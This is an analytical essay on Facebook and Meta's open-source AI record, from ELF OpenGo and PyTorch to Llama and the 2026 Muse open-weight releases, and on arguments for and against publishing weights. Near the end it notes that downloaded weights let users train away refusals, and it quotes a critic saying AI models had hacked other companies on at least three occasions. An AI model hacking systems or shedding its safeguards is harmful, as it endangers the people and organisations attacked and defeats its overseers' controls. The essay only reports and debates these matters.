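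where z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum runs over all moves. (The full formula has a further term that keeps the weights small.) If the network called a game even, with v = 0, and the player won, the first part of the error is 1. If it had predicted 0.9, that part is only 0.01. The second part is smallest when the network's own probabilities match those of the search.

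Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* the release of the code and a trained model under the BSD licence, which permits commercial use. The program had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players, who had unlimited time to think while it took 50 seconds a move. The post also claimed that it had won all 200 games against Leela Zero, the strongest public Go program. Leela Zero's developers pointed out a problem, and it turned out that a flawed set-up had given their program too little time. Facebook replayed the match and corrected the score to 198 to 2 the next day.

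The complaint about AlphaGo was fair for the code and weights, but "secret" is too strong for the method. DeepMind's papers had been enough for Facebook, Tencent and the volunteers behind Leela Zero to build strong programs. The papers did leave some settings unspecified, including one that controls how widely the search explores, so Tian and colleagues (2019, *ELF OpenGo*) had to choose those themselves.

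Facebook's first release had a similar fault. The company said it had built OpenGo to make DeepMind's work reproducible, but Tian and colleagues conceded that nobody could reproduce the 2018 model, because its developers had changed the code during training. They fixed this in February 2019 by releasing a new model, the code that trained it and all 20 million games it had played against itself. The release also included 1,500 intermediate models, according to Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019). In principle, anyone who could run 2,000 GPUs for the nine days needed to reach superhuman strength could now reproduce the model.

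Other developers used Facebook's OpenGo release. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Leela Zero trained partly on data from OpenGo's networks and probably learned faster as a result. The paper's program, KataGo, learned about 50 times as efficiently as OpenGo. Its developers could make that comparison because Facebook had published OpenGo's network and games.

### Open tools and closed data

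Facebook wrote at F8 that it open-sourced the data sets and models "for as much of our research as possible". It could release everything from the Go program because a computer had generated the games, they contained no personal information, and Facebook had no Go business to protect.

The Instagram photos differed on both counts. Publishing 3.5 billion of them would have made the consent problem much worse, because users who later deleted a picture could not have recalled it from every laboratory that had downloaded the set. That is a good reason to keep the photos back, even for a company with no commercial interest in them. But Facebook did have a commercial interest, which Statt raised on the day of the announcement. A competitor could read the paper and use PyTorch for free but would still lack the photos. Because Facebook had both privacy and commercial reasons to withhold them, it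 is impossible to tell from the decision alone which counted for more.

Zuckerberg later told investors that Facebook and Instagram held "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images" (quoted in Werdmuller, 2024, *Zuckerberg's Going to Use Your Instagram Photos to Train His AI Machines*). He estimated that these images and the public videos together made a larger dataset than Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages on which many other developers train their models.

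## Schroepfer's reasons for openness, tested against objections and Meta's later record

Schroepfer does not seem to have written a full defence of openness in AI. He gave three reasons for it himself, in his January 2016 post and June 2021 essay. A fourth, that openness was good business, comes from Soumith Chintala, and Facebook's head of open source made much the same case in more detail.

### Collaboration and wider benefits

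Schroepfer began his 2016 post, which SiliconANGLE reprinted, by saying that AI was still limited. It was improving quickly at particular tasks, but the best systems still failed at tasks a toddler could do. He wrote that Facebook therefore wanted a separate research group that worked in the open with other scientists. FAIR had published more than 40 papers in the previous year and worked with over 20 researchers from more than a dozen institutions.

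He also wrote that because FAIR published all its work, "the very same technology" it developed for Facebook would help science, health care and car safety. At the New York symposium he had heard about image recognition that could spot melanoma nearly as well as the best dermatologists, find planets in Kepler space telescope data, and brake a car to prevent an accident.

His examples support openness less than they seem to. They show that image recognition is useful in many fields, which would be true even if Facebook had published nothing. He did not say that the melanoma or Kepler researchers had used anything from Facebook. The braking systems were already in more than two million cars, so they can hardly have depended on the advances in image recognition that he had announced a month earlier. PyTorch would have been a much better example, but it did not exist yet.

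Later evidence for the claim that hard problems need open collaboration is mixed. Meta has "struggled to keep up" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not shared their models in the same way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). But the closed laboratories may depend on open work too. Soumith Chintala wrote in 2025 that PyTorch was in production "at virtually every major AI company". Open collaboration may help the whole field without giving the company that pays for it a lead.

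### One framework in place of many

In the 2021 essay, Schroepfer compared AI with electric power, the internet and mobile apps. He said a lack of common frameworks had held all three back early on. AI researchers and engineers had been writing code in several incompatible frameworks, so they could not easily share it, evaluate it or build on it. He argued that once people settle on a standard, they get better tools, better suppliers and more customers.

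Facebook had earlier addressed the same problem with ONNX, which left developers free to choose their framework. In the essay, Schroepfer did not mention ONNX and praised developers for converging on a single framework, which Facebook had built.

Jerome Pesenti, who became Facebook's vice-president for AI in 2018, explained part of the change in Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, an interview he gave after leaving. He found the company committed to both PyTorch and Caffe2, with ONNX in the middle, and thought it "such a hack". He told his staff to pick one framework with strong support outside the company. They admitted that Caffe2 had lost its following and that PyTorch was not ready for production. Only TensorFlow had outside support and was ready for production, but the team thought PyTorch's design was better and asked for a chance to make it work.

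An engineer who cared only about ending fragmentation in 2018 would therefore have chosen Google's framework. Facebook backed its own because it thought it had a better product, and it was probably right. But if everyone had already been following the advice in Schroepfer's essay a few years earlier, PyTorch might never have found enough users to improve. Schroepfer accepted that a new technology usually starts with many people convinced that their own way is right, but he did not discuss what a field loses when the alternatives disappear, or how much influence the owner of the winning tool gains.

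The worry about influence has two decent replies. PyTorch's licence lets anyone copy and change it, and Meta handed formal control to a foundation 15 months after the essay. Developers also seem to have chosen PyTorch freely. Pesenti recalled that his team at the start-up he ran before Facebook agreed to standardise on what he thought was TensorFlow, then insisted on PyTorch six months later.

### Faster products

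Schroepfer wrote in the same essay that a common framework had shortened the path from research to Facebook's apps. His example was the work of Cornelia Carapcea, who led the use of AI to keep the company's platforms safe. He said PyTorch was helping her teams in "very measurable ways" but gave no measurements in the text.

This is a good argument for using one framework inside a company, but it does not explain why Facebook gave the framework away. Facebook could have moved all its engineers to a private version of PyTorch and gained the same speed.

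Joe Spisak, who helped lead PyTorch for five years and then led product work on Llama, explained in a July 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, how Facebook benefited from outside research. Outside researchers were constantly publishing new kinds of network as PyTorch code, and because Facebook used the same framework, its engineers could test the code and use the best of it. He said this had been especially useful for detecting harmful content, where Facebook also published data sets, such as one of hateful memes, and saw the outside models improve from week to week.

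Facebook had a similar experience with older software. James Pearce, who ran its open-source programme, told SiliconANGLE (*Give to get*, 2016) that Khan Academy, an education charity, often sent back improvements to React, Facebook's library for building web pages. At Facebook's size, even small speed improvements were worth having. Pearce also noticed that engineers who expected to publish their code wrote it in cleaner, more separate pieces, which other teams at Facebook adopted more quickly.

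Schroepfer's claim holds up reasonably well once these accounts are added to it, but it has limits. Pesenti said that Facebook never fully solved the problem of running so many fast-changing AI systems while he was there, and that PyTorch still lacked much of the supporting software it needed.

### Good business

The evidence that Schroepfer saw openness as a business strategy is one sentence in Chintala's farewell note, where he thanked Schroepfer and Zuckerberg for believing that open-sourcing was "fundamentally important" and "a sound business strategy". Chintala added that they had all followed this strategy "without ever having to discuss it". The note is therefore good evidence that Schroepfer supported open-sourcing but weaker evidence of his reasons, which Chintala may have inferred from Schroepfer's decisions.

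Pearce made the business case in 2016. He said Facebook did not consider much of its technology a competitive advantage, and that sharing it let the company innovate faster. It also helped Facebook recruit and keep engineers, because young engineers expected to be able to show their work outside the company. A company without a good open-source strategy would find hiring "a lot harder", he said.

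When Facebook announced PyTorch 1.0, SiliconANGLE wrote more bluntly that the motive was recruitment. AI specialists were very scarce, and the more students who learned PyTorch at university, the more people would be ready to work at Facebook. The reporter called this self-serving and said the same of Google and TensorFlow.

One objection is that rivals can hire the same graduates and use the same free software. Facebook could accept this because it made its money from advertising, not from selling software. Pesenti said that the return on AI in advertisements and recommendations paid for his department's budget several times over. Rivals still lacked Facebook's users and their data, which the company kept to itself, as it did with the Instagram photos.

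Pearce's argument therefore supports sharing a technology only while it gives the company little advantage over its rivals. In 2016 hardly anyone would have said that a trained model gave such an advantage, but this limit matters a great deal for what Meta did later.

### Safety in Schroepfer's case

Facebook's account of F8 2018 included a passage on using AI responsibly, most of which concerned bias. The company said it tried to hire a diverse staff, reviewed projects for research ethics and privacy, and used an internal tool called Fairness Flow to measure how an algorithm treated particular groups of people. It also cited a feature that had signed up more than 8 million blood donors in South Asia.

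All this is unsigned company text, but Schroepfer also spoke about these subjects himself. His 2019 F8 keynote covered the use of AI to moderate content, according to VentureBeat. In June 2020 a reporter asked him whether Facebook had checked the winning programs in a deepfake detection contest for skin-tone bias. He answered that the real solution was a formal, company-wide process with statistical tests of whether a data set was representative, and that a more representative team would also help.

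These remarks are about harm from Facebook's own systems. No statement by Schroepfer has turned up about what strangers might do with a model that Facebook had released. He discussed the company's commitment to PyTorch and React in Exponential View's podcast interview *Facebook’s Tech Chief* (2020), but the published summary does not mention misuse either. Few of his talks survive in print, so the absence of a statement does not show that he never thought about it. The deepfake contest shows that Facebook knew other people could misuse AI.

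Judging him by the standards of 2026 would also be unfair. PyTorch cannot do anything dangerous until someone supplies a model, data and a lot of computing power. The models Facebook released in his time could recognise pictures, play Go, translate text or hold a simple conversation. Their misuse was a much smaller worry than that of a model that can write working software.

### From tools to Llama

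Meta released its first Llama language model in February 2023, about a year after Schroepfer stepped down as chief technology officer. Zuckerberg made the fullest case for sharing such models in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that displaced its closed rivals. He argued that developers could adapt an open model to their own data without depending on one supplier, and that Meta would avoid being locked into a competitor's system, as it felt it had been with Apple's phones. He cited PyTorch and React as evidence that the approach worked.

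Schroepfer's argument about collaboration applies well to weights and may even be stronger for them. Llama 3.1's largest version took 16,000 GPUs and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train. A university that can't afford that gets little help from a free framework, but it can study or adapt a model someone else has trained. Spisak said he wanted academics and companies to attack Llama and find its weaknesses so Meta could fix them. Researchers still could not repeat the training, which was also true of the hashtag models.

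The argument about fragmentation applies poorly to model weights, because developers have trouble sharing code across different frameworks but not across different models built in PyTorch. Meta nevertheless wanted Llama to become a standard. Spisak said the aim was "maximal adoption", and after many meetings with Zuckerberg the company changed the licence so that developers could use the model's output to train other models. In an August 2026 news story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future supported open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

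Spisak expected the same benefit from Llama as from PyTorch: people outside would improve it, and Meta would use their improvements to build better apps. He also made a business argument close to Pearce's, that Meta did not sell a cloud service and did not need the model to earn money directly. People inside the company had raised "competitive concerns" about giving the technology away, but he was not very worried because Meta was moving so fast.

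Zuckerberg's reasons thus resemble Schroepfer's in several ways, though the complaint about Apple is his own. This is poor evidence that Schroepfer influenced him, because Zuckerberg ran the company throughout and, by Chintala's account, already shared Schroepfer's belief. The evidence for an indirect link, through PyTorch and FAIR, is better. Spisak, who worked on both PyTorch and Llama, said that the PyTorch "ethos" had carried over into Llama. Researchers at FAIR built the first Llama, largely at night while working on AI for mathematics by day. Schroepfer had helped set up FAIR and backed PyTorch, but nothing found so far shows that he had a say in releasing Llama's weights.

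### The objection to releasing weights

When people use a model on Meta's servers, the company can filter their requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses these controls once they download the weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps, but anyone with the weights can weaken the refusals by training it further. Meta also cannot recall the files if it discovers a dangerous ability later.

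The comparison with Linux is weakest on security. Spisak argued that open software is more secure because people can find and fix its bugs faster. That works when users want the fix, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old copy.

Zuckerberg addressed misuse at length in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026. He argued that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would find and repair the weaknesses first. He said defenders would also have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He pointed out that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had recently relied on open models to patch its systems after a security incident.

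He was less confident about biological and chemical weapons, where he thought there were too few precedents to judge how likely an attack was. People had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted governments to control the physical materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful cases began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

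The reply on hacking is plausible in the long run, but it depends on defenders repairing their systems before attackers reach them, and many organisations are slow to make repairs. The reply on biology is weaker. A company can adjust its strategy for a model it hosts, but not for one that thousands of people have already copied, and nobody can patch a human body the way Hugging Face patched its servers. Zuckerberg's strongest point is probably about power. He argued that it would be most dangerous for a few laboratories to build very capable models and keep them for themselves. That is a real risk, but a company can also reduce it by selling access widely without publishing any weights.

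Some critics raise objections that would apply even if Meta kept its weights private. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable, and called for governments to arrange a pause.

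### Which Muse models people can download

Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary product. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

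The first of these was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on the same day as the August 2026 essay. It has 30 billion weights and is small enough to run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

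Meta also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It did so on 15 October, as announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. It would need about 1.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, so the version that runs on those machines must be compressed.

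Three days earlier, Meta had introduced two models that it called its most capable, in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Outsiders can use them only through Meta's own services:

| Model | How outsiders get it | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Download | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Download, or through hosting companies | Open, Muse Model License with limited commercial terms |
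| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta's programming interface (API) and Muse Code, its coding tool | Not offered |
| Muse Wonder | Meta's API and Muse Code | Not offered |
| Muse Wonder Full | Muse Code, for subscribers | Not offered |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* gives the access terms for the two Wonder models. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model but rates Wonder higher, which also implies that Wonder's weights are closed.

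Meta acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations" and gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. In *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's PyTorch team said this training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the guardrails of a hosted service. The same post invited developers to train the model further with PyTorch software, though further training is also how someone would try to remove the safeguards. Meta said the model had met the thresholds in its safety framework and promised a full evaluation report later. Under the structure Zuckerberg announced in August, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. This is a new check on Zuckerberg, who still controls the company.

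Meta's business argument for openness has changed more than its rhetoric. In 2024 Spisak said that Meta was not building a business around its models. By September 2026 Meta was charging developers a cent per image for one Muse model and 18 cents an hour for another that transcribes speech. Under those conditions, Pearce's 2016 reasoning would support withholding the best models, and Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a two-month lead in AI was "incredibly valuable". Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after launching it, though the extra safety training may account for some of the delay.
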